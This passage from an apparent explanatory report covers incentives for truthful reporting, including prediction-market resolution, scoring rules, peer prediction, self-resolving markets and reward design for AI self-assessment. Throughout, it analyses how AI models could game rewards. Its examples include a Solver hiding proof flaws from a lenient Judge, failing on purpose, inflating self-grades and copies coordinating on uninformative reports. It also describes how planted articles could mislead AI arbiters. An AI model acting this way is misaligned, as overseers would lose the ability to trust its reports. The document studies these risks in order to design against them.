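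The proof that manipulation cannot be profitable assumes that someone appeals every manipulated result and that this reviewer always rules correctly. It also assumes that every participating voter checks the evidence and learns the right answer, so it doesn't cover voters who skip the work and guess how the majority will vote. The design therefore still needs a trusted authority, somewhat like Manifold's moderators, but only for appeals.

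Augur, an older forecasting platform, tried to do without such an authority. In *Augur*, Peterson, Krug and colleagues (2018) describe a last resort called a fork, which splits the platform into separate versions, one for each possible answer. Token holders must move to one version and cannot switch later. Peterson and colleagues expect traders to abandon any version based on a lie, so a corrupt majority that won the fork would be left with worthless tokens.

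An attack must move at least as many tokens as the honest side does. It therefore does not pay if

money at stake < share of tokens moved to the true version × total value of all tokens

Peterson and colleagues assume that at least 20% of tokens would move to the true version. They also allow for outside markets that copy Augur's results and hold up to half as much money as Augur's own markets. The tokens must then be worth at least 1.5 ÷ 0.2 = 7.5 times the money in Augur's own markets. Under the most pessimistic assumptions they list, the multiple is about 63. Nobody can verify these assumptions in advance, since the outside markets may be invisible and forks are meant to be rare.

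### An author who controls the source

Even honest voters who check the evidence can give a market's author the result he or she wants if the author controls that evidence. Peterson and colleagues give the example of Serena, who creates an Augur market with outcomes A and B and names her own website as the source. She also chooses herself to make the first report, which Augur allows.

Suppose Serena stakes 100 tokens on A and then changes her website to show B. Honest reporters check the site, see that her report is wrong and stake 200 tokens on B, the amount Augur requires to overturn it. She then changes the site back to A. Other honest reporters check it and stake 300 tokens on A. If nobody objects again, A wins. The reporters who backed B lose their 200 tokens, and Augur divides these among the reporters who backed A in proportion to their stakes. Serena gains 50 tokens, plus anything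 she earns from shares in A.

Each honest reporter followed the rules and correctly reported what the site showed at the time. A larger or less concentrated group of voters would not have helped, because they would all have consulted the same site. A Proposer in self-play can likewise determine the result when it supplies the answer key, even if a program does the marking.

Peterson and colleagues advise reporters to publicise such markets and agree to declare them invalid. Serena then loses her deposit, which Augur returns only for valid markets. However, an invalid market with two outcomes pays half the full value of every share, so someone who bought shares in an unlikely outcome at a tenth of their full value would receive five times what they paid. An author who held such shares could therefore profit from writing an invalid question, unless the deposit exceeded the gain.

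A trader who did not write the question may also influence the source that settles it. Rahman and colleagues cite evidence consistent with traders moving the price of Bitcoin just before very short markets on that price closed. Challenging the settlement would not help, because the feed would have reported the manipulated price correctly. *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch* notes that researchers found this manipulation in five-minute markets but not in fifteen-minute ones, so the question author's choice of time limit also matters.

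Honest authors can cause problems too, as in Kalshi's student-loan market. Similarly, in 2006 the betting site TradeSports ruled against traders who had correctly predicted a North Korean missile launch, because its rules required the US Department of Defense to confirm the launch and the department had not done so.

Other criteria leave the correct answer unclear. A 2025 Polymarket question on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July drew more than $200 million in trades. He appeared at a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers, and traders disagreed about whether this was a suit. UMA's voters decided it was not. Some traders accused them of bias, while a UMA co-founder denied any manipulation. The appeal system that Liu and colleagues propose would not settle such a case, because it can punish a wrong vote only when there is a definite right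 answer.

Polymarket can add clarifying notes to a market after trading has begun. A note can resolve an ambiguity before the vote, but as Rahman and colleagues point out, it can also change the bet people have already made.

### AI models as arbiters

An AI arbiter would own no shares or tokens and would not need to guess how others would vote. Wen and colleagues tested how closely five language models could reproduce UMA's decisions in 259 disputed markets. They told each model to search the web only for information from before the decision, asked it three times and took its most common answer.

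| Model | Agreement with UMA's final result |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.6% |
| Qwen Max | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.0% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 71.4% |

These figures measure agreement with voters, not accuracy. A perfectly accurate model would lose points wherever the voters were wrong, as they were in the minerals market. If voters were right in 95% of these disputes, a model that agreed with them 90% of the time could be right in 85% to 95% of cases. The time limit was only an instruction, so a model might still have come across later reports of the result.

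Kota tested whether several models would do better than one on 1,189 questions from Kalshi, using the exchange's own rulings as the correct answers. Three models from different companies received the same search results for each question. In one version, they answered separately and then voted. In the other, each model also read the others' reasoning and could change its answer before the vote.

| Method | Accuracy |
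|---|---|
| Best single model | 82.4% |
| Separate answers, simple majority | 82.9% |
| Separate answers, weighted by confidence | 83.4% |
| Answers after discussion | 76.1% |

Discussion made the results worse than those of any single model. Kota's explanation is that confident but wrong models led others to abandon correct answers. Secret ballots give human voters some protection from this kind of influence.

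Voting without discussion helped only slightly because the models made many of the same mistakes. When DeepSeek's model was wrong, Meta's Llama was also wrong 77% of the time. Three independent models with about 82% accuracy each would reach about 91% by majority vote. Panels of judges used during training also shared errors, although there the training pushed the Solver towards answers that fooled them. The models in Kota's test all saw the same search results, so missing or misleading evidence could affect all three.

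Kota therefore suggests settling a question automatically only when all three models agree with high confidence, and sending the rest to people. The models were right 97.9% of the time on the 47% of questions that met this standard, which implies they were right only about 71% of the time on the rest. Kota ranked and scored the same set of questions, so accuracy on new questions could be somewhat lower. About 12 of the roughly 560 automatic decisions would still have been wrong, and nobody would have reviewed them unless a trader objected.

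The models in these two tests date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be more accurate. Greater accuracy would help with difficult evidence, but it would not protect an arbiter that has to rely on Serena's website. Outsiders could also mislead an AI arbiter by planting false articles where it is likely to search, and the financial reward for doing so would grow with the money in the market.

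## Payment rules that make truthful reporting the best choice

Besides changing who decides the outcome, researchers have looked for payment formulas under which people earn the most by reporting honestly. The best known is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts.

### The Brier score

A forecaster reports a probability q that an event will happen. Let y be 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score is (q − y)², a loss that the forecaster wants to keep small. If the forecaster believes the probability is p, the expected loss is

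p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The term p(1 − p) doesn't depend on the report. The term (q − p)² is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so the forecaster does best by reporting exactly what they believe. This makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule. For a forecaster who believes 0.6, the expected losses are:

| Report | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
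| Expected loss | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.40 |

If the loss were the unsquared distance between q and y, the same forecaster would expect to lose 0.48 by reporting 0.6 and only 0.40 by reporting 1, and so would exaggerate. Another proper rule, the logarithmic score, pays the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome.

Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, points out that these guarantees hold only for people who care about their average score, not risk. The forecaster above loses either 0.16 or 0.36 by reporting 0.6, but always loses 0.25 by reporting 0.5. Someone who dislikes risk might report 0.5, accepting a slightly worse average to avoid the larger loss.

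Lehmann also notes that honesty stays the best choice even if a check is unlikely. If an examiner scores only one report in ten, reporting 1 instead of 0.6 lowers the average payment by 0.016 instead of 0.16, and the examiner can restore the original incentive by multiplying the penalty by ten. This works because an unchecked report earns nothing. In the mixture described in the theory section, by contrast, the model's own grade counted whenever nobody checked, so the model still gained by inflating it.

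### When the reporter decides the outcome

The derivation assumes that the forecaster cannot affect y. Suppose the author of the thesis market receives a Brier score for forecasting whether the thesis will be finished. The author can report 1, declare the thesis finished and lose nothing. An honest author who gives the thesis a 60% chance of being finished expects to lose 0.24.

Even an author who made an honest forecast has a reason to lie about the outcome. After forecasting a 0.6 chance of success and failing, the author loses 0.36 by admitting the failure but only 0.16 by claiming success. Similarly, a model that writes both a confidence level and the verdict on its own answer can pair "100% confident" with "correct" every time and appear perfectly calibrated.

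An outside judge would stop the false verdicts, but the reporter may still control the outcome. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) gives the example of an admissions committee member who can veto a candidate. This member can ensure that their rating matches the outcome by making it negative. Checking the facts would reveal no error, because the candidate really is rejected.

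### When the reporter chooses the task

If an outsider decides every outcome correctly and the reporter is always honest, the expected loss is p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5 and is zero at 0 and 1. A reporter who can choose tasks will therefore prefer one whose result is certain.

| Choice | Chance of success | Honest report | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt a hard proof | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
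| Add 1 + 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Hand in a blank page | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Deliberate failure scores as well as success, even though every report in the table is true. The rule rewards accurate forecasts, as designed, and an agent that submits a blank page can easily predict that it will fail. The expression p(1 − p) appeared earlier as a reward for a Proposer, where it favoured tasks of medium difficulty. Here it is a loss and has the opposite effect, so a single model that received both with equal weight would have no preference between tasks.

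A bonus of 1 for success makes the expected total p − p(1 − p) = p². The blank page now earns 0 and the hard proof 0.36, so failing on purpose is no longer a good strategy. But the best choice is still the easiest task, adding 1 + 1, which earns 1.

Paying the reporter only for doing better than other people's forecasts would remove the profit from succeeding at easy tasks, because everyone already expects success, but it would make sabotage very profitable. If outsiders give a task a 90% chance of success, a reporter who predicts success and succeeds has a loss only 0.01 lower than theirs, while one who predicts failure and then fails on purpose has a loss 0.81 lower. Someone other than the reporter therefore has to choose the tasks, or at least set the reward for success high enough to outweigh the gain from failing.

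### Paying for agreement

A scoring rule needs an outcome, but some questions never produce one that outsiders can see. Lehmann's examples include side effects that only the patient feels, the consequences of a policy that a government did not adopt, and events too far in the future. In these cases, the payment can depend only on other people's reports.

The simplest method pays two people if their answers match. Von Ahn and Dabbish used it in a computer game in 2004 to collect labels for images. Lehmann illustrates its weakness with a picture of an Iberian lynx. If a player recognises the species but doubts that the other player will, they do better by typing just "lynx". The game rewards guessing what most people would say, so players keep specialist knowledge to themselves.

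Miller and colleagues give an example in which a product is equally likely to be good or poor. Buyers have a good experience with 85% of good products and 45% of poor ones, so 65% of all experiences are good. A buyer who has just had a bad experience should lower their estimate of the chance that the next buyer has a good one, but only from 65% to 54%. If a matching report pays $1 and the other buyer is honest, this buyer expects 54 cents for reporting "good" and 46 cents for truthfully reporting "bad".

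Paying people for agreeing with each other therefore encourages honesty only when each person thinks their own experience is the one others are most likely to report. Training a model on majority votes among its own answers rewards agreement in the same way.

### Peer prediction

Miller and colleagues also compare a buyer's report with another buyer's, but they reward the accuracy of a forecast based on the first report. The first buyer reports only "good" or "bad". The payer uses this report to calculate how likely the other buyer is to report each experience, then scores that forecast against the other buyer's actual report with a proper scoring rule. The forecast probability that the other buyer will report "good" is 71% if the first buyer reports "good" and 54% if the first buyer reports "bad".

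With the logarithmic score, the expected payments are:

| Buyer's experience | Reports "good" | Reports "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Good | −0.60 | −0.66 |
| Bad | −0.75 | −0.69 |

Honesty is now the better choice in both rows. The buyer who had a bad experience still thinks the other buyer will probably report "good", but the 54% forecast already reflects this. The payer can add a constant to make the payments positive.

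The differences are small, which matters when an honest report takes work. A buyer who reports "good" without trying the product expects about −0.66 points, while one who tries it and reports honestly expects −0.63 on average. To make trying the product worth 1 dollar of effort, the payer would have to offer more than 40 dollars per point.

The method also needs several things to be true:

- The payer knows how common good products are and how often each kind of product satisfies buyers, and buyers have the same beliefs.
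- Once the product's quality is fixed, one buyer's experience says nothing more about another's.
- Different experiences lead to different forecasts of what others will report.
- Buyers want the highest average payment, and each expects the others to be honest.

Honesty is then an equilibrium, meaning that no buyer gains by being the only one to change strategy, but there are other equilibria. If every buyer reports "good" regardless of experience, each earns −0.34, compared with an average of −0.63 for honest reporting. A single buyer who switched to "bad" would earn −0.62. When every buyer reports "good", the payer pays more than under honest reporting and learns nothing about the product.

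*Eliciting Informative Feedback* concerns human reviewers, but *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies the idea to language models. It rates a model by how much its answers help a separate expert model predict what other models will answer.

### The Bayesian truth serum

Peer prediction requires the payer to know the probabilities in advance. In 2004, Drazen Prelec proposed the Bayesian truth serum, which replaces this knowledge with a second question. Each person gives an answer and also estimates what share of people will give each answer. The estimate earns more the closer it is to the actual shares. The answer earns

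ln(actual share giving this answer ÷ average estimate of that share)

where the average is a geometric mean. An answer therefore pays well if it turns out to be more common than people expected.

In the product example, buyers with a good experience estimate that 29% of buyers will report "bad", and those with a bad experience estimate 46%. Suppose the product is poor and a large group answers honestly. Then 55% report "bad", more than the average estimate of about 37%, so reporting "bad" earns about 0.4. Reporting "good" loses about 0.3 because that answer is less common than estimated.

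A buyer who had a bad experience believes there is a 79% chance that the product is poor. Averaging over both possibilities, this buyer expects to gain 0.15 by reporting "bad" and to lose 0.19 by reporting "good". This is because people treat their own experience as evidence about everyone else's. Someone who had a bad experience expects more bad experiences than the average person does, and so expects the group's estimate of how common they are to be too low.

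Respondents must still share starting beliefs, although the payer no longer needs to know them. The group must be large enough that one person's answer barely changes the averages, and each person must expect the others to be honest. The method is also hard to explain. Lehmann reviews more than 25 such methods and argues that most are so complicated that respondents can't see how their answers affect their pay, so the incentive doesn't work. This problem may be smaller for a model in training, because training reinforces reports that received higher rewards whether or not the model understands why.

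None of these methods helps much with a question like "Will I enjoy moving to Miami?" They need other people with related evidence, and other people have little evidence about what the person asking would enjoy.

### A market that settles itself

Lehmann also describes a method that scores each report against the average of everyone's reports. This average is usually closer to the truth than any single report, but the method does not fully guarantee honesty. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, instead score each trader against a later one, who has seen more evidence. Their market works as follows:

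1. Traders arrive one at a time. Each has some private evidence, sees all the earlier forecasts and reports a probability once.
2. After every report, the market ends with a small fixed probability, so nobody knows in advance who will be last.
3. The last k traders receive a flat fee. The market scores everyone else against the final forecast.

If a trader moves the forecast from q₀ to q and the final forecast is r, the trader earns

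r × ln(q/q₀) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − q₀))

Say the forecast starts at 50% and a trader raises it to 80%. If the final forecast is 94%, the trader earns 0.39. If it is 50%, the trader loses 0.22. A trader who leaves the forecast unchanged earns nothing.

The random ending limits the power of the last trader, whose forecast determines everyone else's pay. If one trader in ten wants to distort the result, the last trader will be one of them about 10% of the time, and none of them can tell whether they are last when they trade.

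### Why honesty is an equilibrium

The payment formula gives each trader the highest expected score for reporting what they expect the final forecast to be. To make traders honest, the market must therefore ensure that this expectation equals the trader's own belief.

Suppose the starting forecast is 50% and each trader has a clue that is right 80% of the time. A trader whose clue points to YES now puts the chance of YES at 80% and reports that. A single later trader, who believes this report and has one more clue, then sets the final forecast. A second clue for YES, which has a 68% chance, would raise the forecast to 94%, and a clue for NO would lower it to 50%. The average is 0.68 × 94% + 0.32 × 50% = 80%, which matches the first trader's belief. More evidence may change the forecast, but an honest trader expects no change on average.

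This works only if the later trader sees the first trader's report. If the report were hidden, the later trader would start from 50%, and the first trader would expect a final forecast of only 61%. The first trader would then profit most by reporting 61% instead of 80%.

But a trader can also use a visible report to mislead the next trader. In an example from Srinivasan and colleagues, the forecast starts at 50%, and the first trader's evidence justifies either 49% or 99%. The next trader knows almost nothing. If the evidence justifies 49%, the first trader earns about 0 by reporting honestly. Claiming 99% instead pulls the next forecast up to 99% and earns the first trader about 0.64.

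The remedy is to put enough other traders between the report and the final forecast. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that a false report can move the expected final forecast away from the trader's true belief by at most

¼ × ((1 − η)/η − η/(1 − η)) × (1 − δ)^k

Here η is the lowest probability of any clue, and 1 − δ measures how similar the clues look under YES and NO for the least informed trader. With clues that are right 80% of the time, η is 0.2 and 1 − δ is 0.8, so the limit is 0.94 × 0.8^k, which shrinks by a fifth with each additional trader. Once this influence is small enough, a false report gains less score from it than it loses by missing the final forecast.

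In this case, the formula for k guarantees honesty with six later traders. If some traders have clues that are right 80% of the time and others only 60%, it requires 179 later traders. A market meant to score 20 traders would then need about 200 traders on average. These numbers are enough to guarantee honesty, but fewer traders may be enough in practice.

### What the proof needs

The proof assumes that everyone starts with the same beliefs about the question and about what each possible clue would mean. Otherwise, later traders cannot work out the evidence behind a report. In *Carroll Mechanisms*, Brown and McCormick (2026) consider a market with two groups that start with different beliefs. If the last trader came from the first group and ignored the second group's reports, the market would still pay the second group according to the first group's beliefs. Brown and McCormick conclude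 that such a market probably does not make truthful reporting the best choice in general. Plenty of independent evidence would reduce the problem, because it eventually outweighs the groups' starting beliefs.

Traders' clues must also be independent once the true answer is fixed. Two doctors who each examine a patient can meet this condition, but not if they both rely on the same faulty test result. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that ordinary prediction markets need the same condition to guarantee honesty. If it fails, an ordinary market still pays according to the real outcome, whereas a self-resolving market can pay only according to the traders' reports.

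The pool of traders has to be large enough, and k has to be a number of people, not trades. Brown and McCormick worry about markets that do not verify identities. In such a market, one person could make the last k trades under different names, and those trades would not contain k independent pieces of evidence.

### Copies of one model

A developer could try to run such a market with copies of a single model, for example to judge proofs that no person can check. The copies would probably satisfy the assumption of shared starting beliefs better than people do, since they have the same training. But they are likely to violate the assumption of independence.

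Suppose half of all proofs are flawed, and every copy of the model recognises all the valid proofs but misses the error in the same fifth of the flawed ones. If the first copy finds no flaw, the chance that the proof is valid is 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.1), or 83%. The chance stays at 83% if a hundred more copies find no flaw, because they all miss the same errors. If the copies treat one another as independent, their forecast will rise to nearly 100%.

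The truthfulness proof is still relevant to this market, but for a different question. Given the model's usual verdict on a proof, the copies' individual verdicts differ only by chance and are close to independent. The market therefore gives the copies a reason to forecast honestly what the model usually concludes. A majority vote measures the same thing, and both methods have the same weakness when the model's most common answer is wrong.

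Giving the copies different documents, tools or tests would make their evidence more independent. Using different models may help less than hoped, because the AI arbiters in Kota's test made many of the same mistakes.

Payment rules that make truthful reporting an equilibrium can still fail if agents coordinate, because an equilibrium only rules out gains for an agent that changes strategy alone. Copies of a model that receive the same instructions may reason their way to the same strategy without communicating, and each training update changes all of them at once.

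The product example shows how this could tip a system into dishonesty. If everyone else is honest, a buyer with a bad experience loses by reporting "good". Once about one in five of the other buyers with bad experiences report "good", doing the same pays more than honesty, and every buyer who joins in strengthens the incentive. A crowd of strangers might never reach this threshold, but a model that is lenient before any training, as the Judge in Zhou's maths experiment was, could start above it.

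### When everyone reports the same thing

Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge that their market also has uninformative equilibria, in which all traders give the same forecast whatever their evidence. They reply that such traders earn nothing, because the formula pays only for changing the previous forecast in the right direction. Honest traders expect to earn something. In the example above, an honest move from 50% to 80% earns 0.19 on average.

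This improves on peer prediction, where the uninformative strategy paid more than honesty, but the first trader can still profit from that strategy. If everyone reports 99%, the first trader earns 0.64 for moving the forecast from 50% to 99%, and the rest earn nothing. Honest traders who moved the forecast to either 90% or 10% would earn about 0.37 between them. Separate people who know they are not first would still prefer honesty. But copies of one AI agent, placed in random order, would each earn more on average by always reporting 99%, unless honest trading could reach about the same certainty. The incentive to do this is therefore greatest when the evidence is weak.

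Traders could also swap the meanings of YES and NO, and the payments would work just as well. Srinivasan and colleagues regard this as "exceedingly unlikely" because everyone would have to make the same switch. That argument is convincing when the traders are strangers, but less so when they are copies of one model, which might all misread an ambiguous question in the same way.

A third possibility is that traders can alternate between forecasts of 0% and 100% if the market scores each trader against someone a fixed, even number of places later. Each trader then reverses the previous forecast and perfectly matches the one they are scored against, earning an unlimited payment. Scoring everyone against the final trader, or choosing the reference trader at random, prevents this.

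### The lack of an anchor in fact

The more basic objection is that nothing connects such a market to the true answer to its question. *Self-resolving*, a topic page on Manifold, compares markets that settle on their own price to a "Keynesian beauty contest". John Maynard Keynes described a newspaper competition in which readers win by picking the faces that other readers pick, so their own taste doesn't matter. The objection is older than the 2023 design. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets* (2024), a blog post about that design, recalls that its author criticised the book *Predictocracy* in 2008 for proposing contracts that pay out without reference to the truth.

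Srinivasan and colleagues answer that the forecast of a trader who has seen enough independent evidence is a reasonable stand-in for the truth. They also suggest that an organiser could place k trusted people at the end of the market. Earlier traders would then have a reason to be honest, because they would expect an honest final forecast. This is a good answer where such people exist, but it relies on an outside judge again.

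The proof shows that honesty can sustain itself without trusted people, but not that traders will settle on it. The evidence on human behaviour is mixed. Ahlstrom-Vij's *Self-resolving Information Markets* compared an earlier kind of self-resolving market with otherwise identical ordinary ones and found practically the same average accuracy, but *Self-resolving* cites many experiments on Manifold as evidence that the idea generally works badly. People in an experiment may answer the question as asked without looking for a more profitable strategy, while a model that trains on the payments for thousands of rounds is more likely to find one. Srinivasan and colleagues call for tests of their design on both verifiable and unverifiable questions.

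*Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) proposes paying traders for evidence as well as forecasts, and using that evidence to settle the market when no outside resolution is possible. Other people could then examine the evidence, though it could still mislead them if it were false or one-sided.

For questions that would be too expensive to investigate every time, *Self-resolving* recommends resolving a random selection of markets in the normal way and cancelling the rest. Cancelling the unchecked markets keeps truthful reporting the most profitable choice, whereas settling them on the final forecast rewards traders for matching each other. Suppose a trader believes the probability is 60%, expects everyone else to report 99%, and knows that 10% of markets get a real check. If the other 90% settle on the final forecast, the trader's most profitable report is 0.1 × 60% + 0.9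 × 99%, or about 95%. If the organiser cancels them, it is 60%. The drawback is that traders then earn only a tenth as much on average for a good forecast, unless the organiser raises the payments to compensate.

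## Tests of truthful self-reporting in people and in AI models

The payment rules in the last section assume that people understand the incentives and respond to them. To test this, researchers need either questions whose answers they know but do not use to set the pay, or a comparison group that makes the same choice for real. Srinivasan and colleagues describe such tests as limited and their results as mixed. Lehmann reviews the tests and concludes that the evidence is still too weak to recommend the rules for science, policy or business.

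### Telling people that honesty pays

Weaver and Prelec (2013) asked people which names they recognised from a list that mixed real people and technical terms with invented names. Any claim to recognise an invented name had to be false. One group received a flat fee. The researchers paid another group using a formula called the Bayesian truth serum and told them, without explaining the formula, that truthful answers would earn the most. This group claimed to recognise fewer invented names. In some trials, people also earned a little for every name they claimed to know. Those on a flat fee then exaggerated more, but telling people that truthful answers would earn the most almost cancelled this effect.

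Two studies compared what people said they would give with what others gave when the money was real.

| Study | Real money | Hypothetical question | Hypothetical question, told that honesty pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaver and Prelec: share of earnings donated | 44% | 77% | 47% |
| Barrage and Lee (2010): share voting to fund a public good | 40% | 81% | 66% |

In the second study, the claim removed only about a third of the exaggeration, and it worked only on women and inexperienced participants. Warning people beforehand about the tendency to exaggerate was just as effective.

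Participants who never see the scoring formula cannot respond to it, so these experiments mostly test the effect of telling people that honesty pays, which Lehmann calls the "intimidation method". That claim can be false. In a survey that asked experts to forecast energy prices, the truth serum gave high scores to experts who expected Australian oil prices to rise by 11–25% or by more than 50%, but a negative score to those who expected 26–50%, who would have scored higher by lying.

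There is less evidence about the formula itself. In one experiment, Weaver and Prelec showed people their scores after each answer but made no claim about honesty. People said they recognized fewer invented names as the survey went on, so they may have learned from the scores. But Frank and colleagues (2017) found little added effect from live scores when they asked people to report coin flips and dice rolls, with extra pay for heads and high numbers. In that study, the claim about honesty reduced exaggeration.

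Gao and colleagues (2014) tested peer prediction most directly. Participants played a simple version many times, having been shown what each combination of reports would pay. They soon settled on false reports that paid more than honest ones, while a group on flat pay was more truthful. The test favoured flat pay because participants only had to pass on a signal they had already seen. But reinforcement learning also gives a model many rounds with a clear payoff, so the result is a relevant warning.

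Payments seem more useful when finding the truth takes work. Baillon, Peker and van der Zee (2025) asked people to guess which of two boxes was the "true" one. Before guessing, they could do an extra unpaid task to see a marble drawn from the true box. Those who bet on the real outcome did the most extra tasks, those whose pay depended on other people's guesses did fewer, and those on flat pay did the fewest. More effort led to more accurate guesses.

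Karger and colleagues (2021) had 1,284 people make forecasts, and paid some of them for predicting what a group of proven forecasters would say. The forecasts from those participants were clearly more accurate than those of people with no incentive, and about as accurate as those of people paid according to the real outcome. However, participants had good reason to treat the proven forecasters as a stand-in for the truth, so paying participants to match one another might have worked less well.

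Many people answer honestly without special incentives. Baillon, Bleichrodt and Granic (2022) asked about health, well-being and language skills, and found no difference between answers given for a flat fee and those given under the truth serum. Lehmann concludes that simply asking mostly works well, and that any payment rule should have to do better. An unrewarded model can also be reasonably honest, but less reliably. When its grade did not affect its reward, the model that Africa and Ting trained graded film reviews with little inflation but greatly overrated its summaries.

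### Scoring a model's confidence against known answers

Ordinary training on questions with known answers pays a model the same for a lucky guess as for a confident correct answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a Brier score. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and an answer key sets c to 1 if the answer is correct and to 0 otherwise. The reward is

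c − (q − c)²

An answer given with full confidence scores 1 if it is correct and −1 if it is wrong. An honest model with a chance p of being right has an expected score of p², as in the last section's example with a bonus for success, so it gains nothing by failing on purpose.

This depends on the scoring rule. If the logarithmic score replaced the Brier score, a model that honestly reports 50% confidence would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. It could earn 0 by writing nonsense and reporting 0% confidence. Deliberate failure would score better than an honest attempt whenever the chance of success was below about 65%. Damani and colleagues prove that the Brier score avoids this problem because its penalty has a limit.

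The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from more than one paragraph. For two-thirds of the questions, they removed some or all of the relevant paragraphs, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. The table shows calibration error, the average gap between the model's stated confidence and how often it was right.

| Training | Accuracy on HotpotQA | Calibration error on HotpotQA | Accuracy on six other tests | Calibration error on six other tests |
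|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Training with the Brier score nearly removed the error on familiar questions, with little loss of accuracy. In a separate run on maths, it reduced the error from 0.26 to 0.10. Asking the model trained only for correctness to reason about its uncertainty helped much less, lowering its error from 0.37 to 0.34.

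The error of 0.21 on unfamiliar tests is large, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be right. A second model, trained only to predict whether the first one's answers were correct, did almost as well, with errors of 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on the unfamiliar tests. A separate model can therefore also provide a useful confidence level, but self-reporting avoids the need to run two models.

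Damani and colleagues did not test the method without an answer key, but the formula shows what would happen. A model that set c itself could always earn the full reward, as the last section explained. If a copy of the model set c, the model would earn the most by reporting the chance that the copy accepts the answer. After training, the Judge in Zhou's maths experiment accepted 91% of wrong answers. A model trained against such a Judge would earn the most by stating 91% confidence in answers it knew to be wrong.

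### Paying for an admitted error

A program can't check a proof against an answer key, so the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained a Judge to assess proofs. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that when they asked a model to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to rate the proof correct even when a separate Judge easily found flaws.

Researchers had mathematicians score a sample of machine-written proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed), and trained a model, the Judge, to give the same scores. The Judge could give the right score for an invented reason, so they also trained a second model, again on mathematicians' ratings, to check whether the flaws the Judge reported were real. Using this checker in training raised the quality of the Judge's analyses from 0.85 to 0.96, as rated by the checker itself.

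The Solver then writes a proof, analyses it and gives it a score. If the format is right, its reward is

0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m

Here s is the Judge's score for the proof, s′ is the Solver's own score, and m is the second checker's rating of the Solver's analysis.

If the Solver finds a fatal gap in its proof that it cannot repair, it can admit the gap and score the proof 0, or hide the gap and claim a 1. The table assumes that the second checker gives the analysis full marks whenever the two scores match.

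| Solver's choice | Judge finds the gap | Judge misses the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Admits the gap | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| Hides the gap | 0 | 1 |

If the Judge misses 10% of such gaps, the Solver's average reward is 0.29 for admitting a gap and 0.10 for hiding it. The two rewards are equal when the Judge misses half of the gaps. A Judge as lenient as Zhou's would miss 91%, making the average reward 0.91 for hiding and only 0.71 for admitting. If there were no Judge and the Solver's own score counted as s, the reward for hiding would always be 1. These figures follow from the formula, and Shao and colleagues did not run such tests.

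Without the second term, a Solver would receive the same reward whether it admitted its errors or hid them, because only the Judge's score for the proof would count. The weights also protect the quality of the work, because a valid proof with an accurate self-assessment receives a reward of 1, while a Solver that fails on purpose and admits it loses most of that reward.

The formula is less effective at rewarding doubt. Suppose the Solver thinks its proof has a 60% chance of being valid and is otherwise fatally flawed. If it gives itself a 1, it has a 60% chance of matching the Judge's score and earning the full accuracy reward. A self-score of 0.5 always earns half of that reward, so claiming a 1 has the higher expected reward. Like the unsquared distance in the last section, this rule rewards the best single guess instead of an honest probability.

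DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded these proofs, so the results do not depend on the Judge's grades. However, the proofs came from an extensive search that started with 64 proofs per problem and 64 analyses of each proof.

Other results are more informative about self-assessment. When the model attempted each problem in an olympiad set 32 separate times, the Judge also gave well above average scores to the proofs the model rated highest. When the model failed to solve competition problems, it usually identified the real flaws in its attempts. These results are good evidence that the trained model can assess its own proofs, but they don't show how much the 0.24 term contributed. Measuring that would require a run without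 the term.

The instructions also include the warning "If you cheat, we will know". The claim in the human experiments was similar, but here the training repeatedly backs it up.

The Solver also started each round of training as a copy of the Judge, and later Judges started from a model that combined both roles. The outside evidence came from the mathematicians' scores, but automatic labels replaced these in the last two rounds. For these labels, the Judge analysed each new proof many times, and the second checker reviewed any flaws it reported. A proof received the lowest score that enough confirmed analyses supported, or full marks if the checker confirmed no flaws.

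Shao and colleagues report that these labels agreed well with experts' judgments. After a start that depended on human scores, the pair could therefore run for a while without new ones. But if the Judge never notices a certain kind of error, proofs containing it would get full marks however many analyses the Judge wrote, and the next Judge would learn to accept such proofs as valid.

### Confessions with a reward of their own

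DeepSeek's Solver gets a single reward for the proof and the self-assessment together, while OpenAI rewards the answer and the self-report separately. After its main answer, the model writes a confession, in which it lists what the answer should have achieved and reports whether it did. A Judge scores the confession only for honesty. According to OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest*, admitting to a violation raises the confession's reward and doesn't lower the model's other rewards. A model that cheated on a task can therefore keep the reward it got by cheating and get another for admitting it.

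The Judge has no answer key and can be fooled. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that honesty can still earn more reward than lying. Suppose the Judge accepts a false denial with probability d and an honest admission with probability h. Honesty earns more whenever h is greater than d, even if d is as high as 50%. They expect h to be high because checking a violation the model has admitted is easier than finding it unaided.

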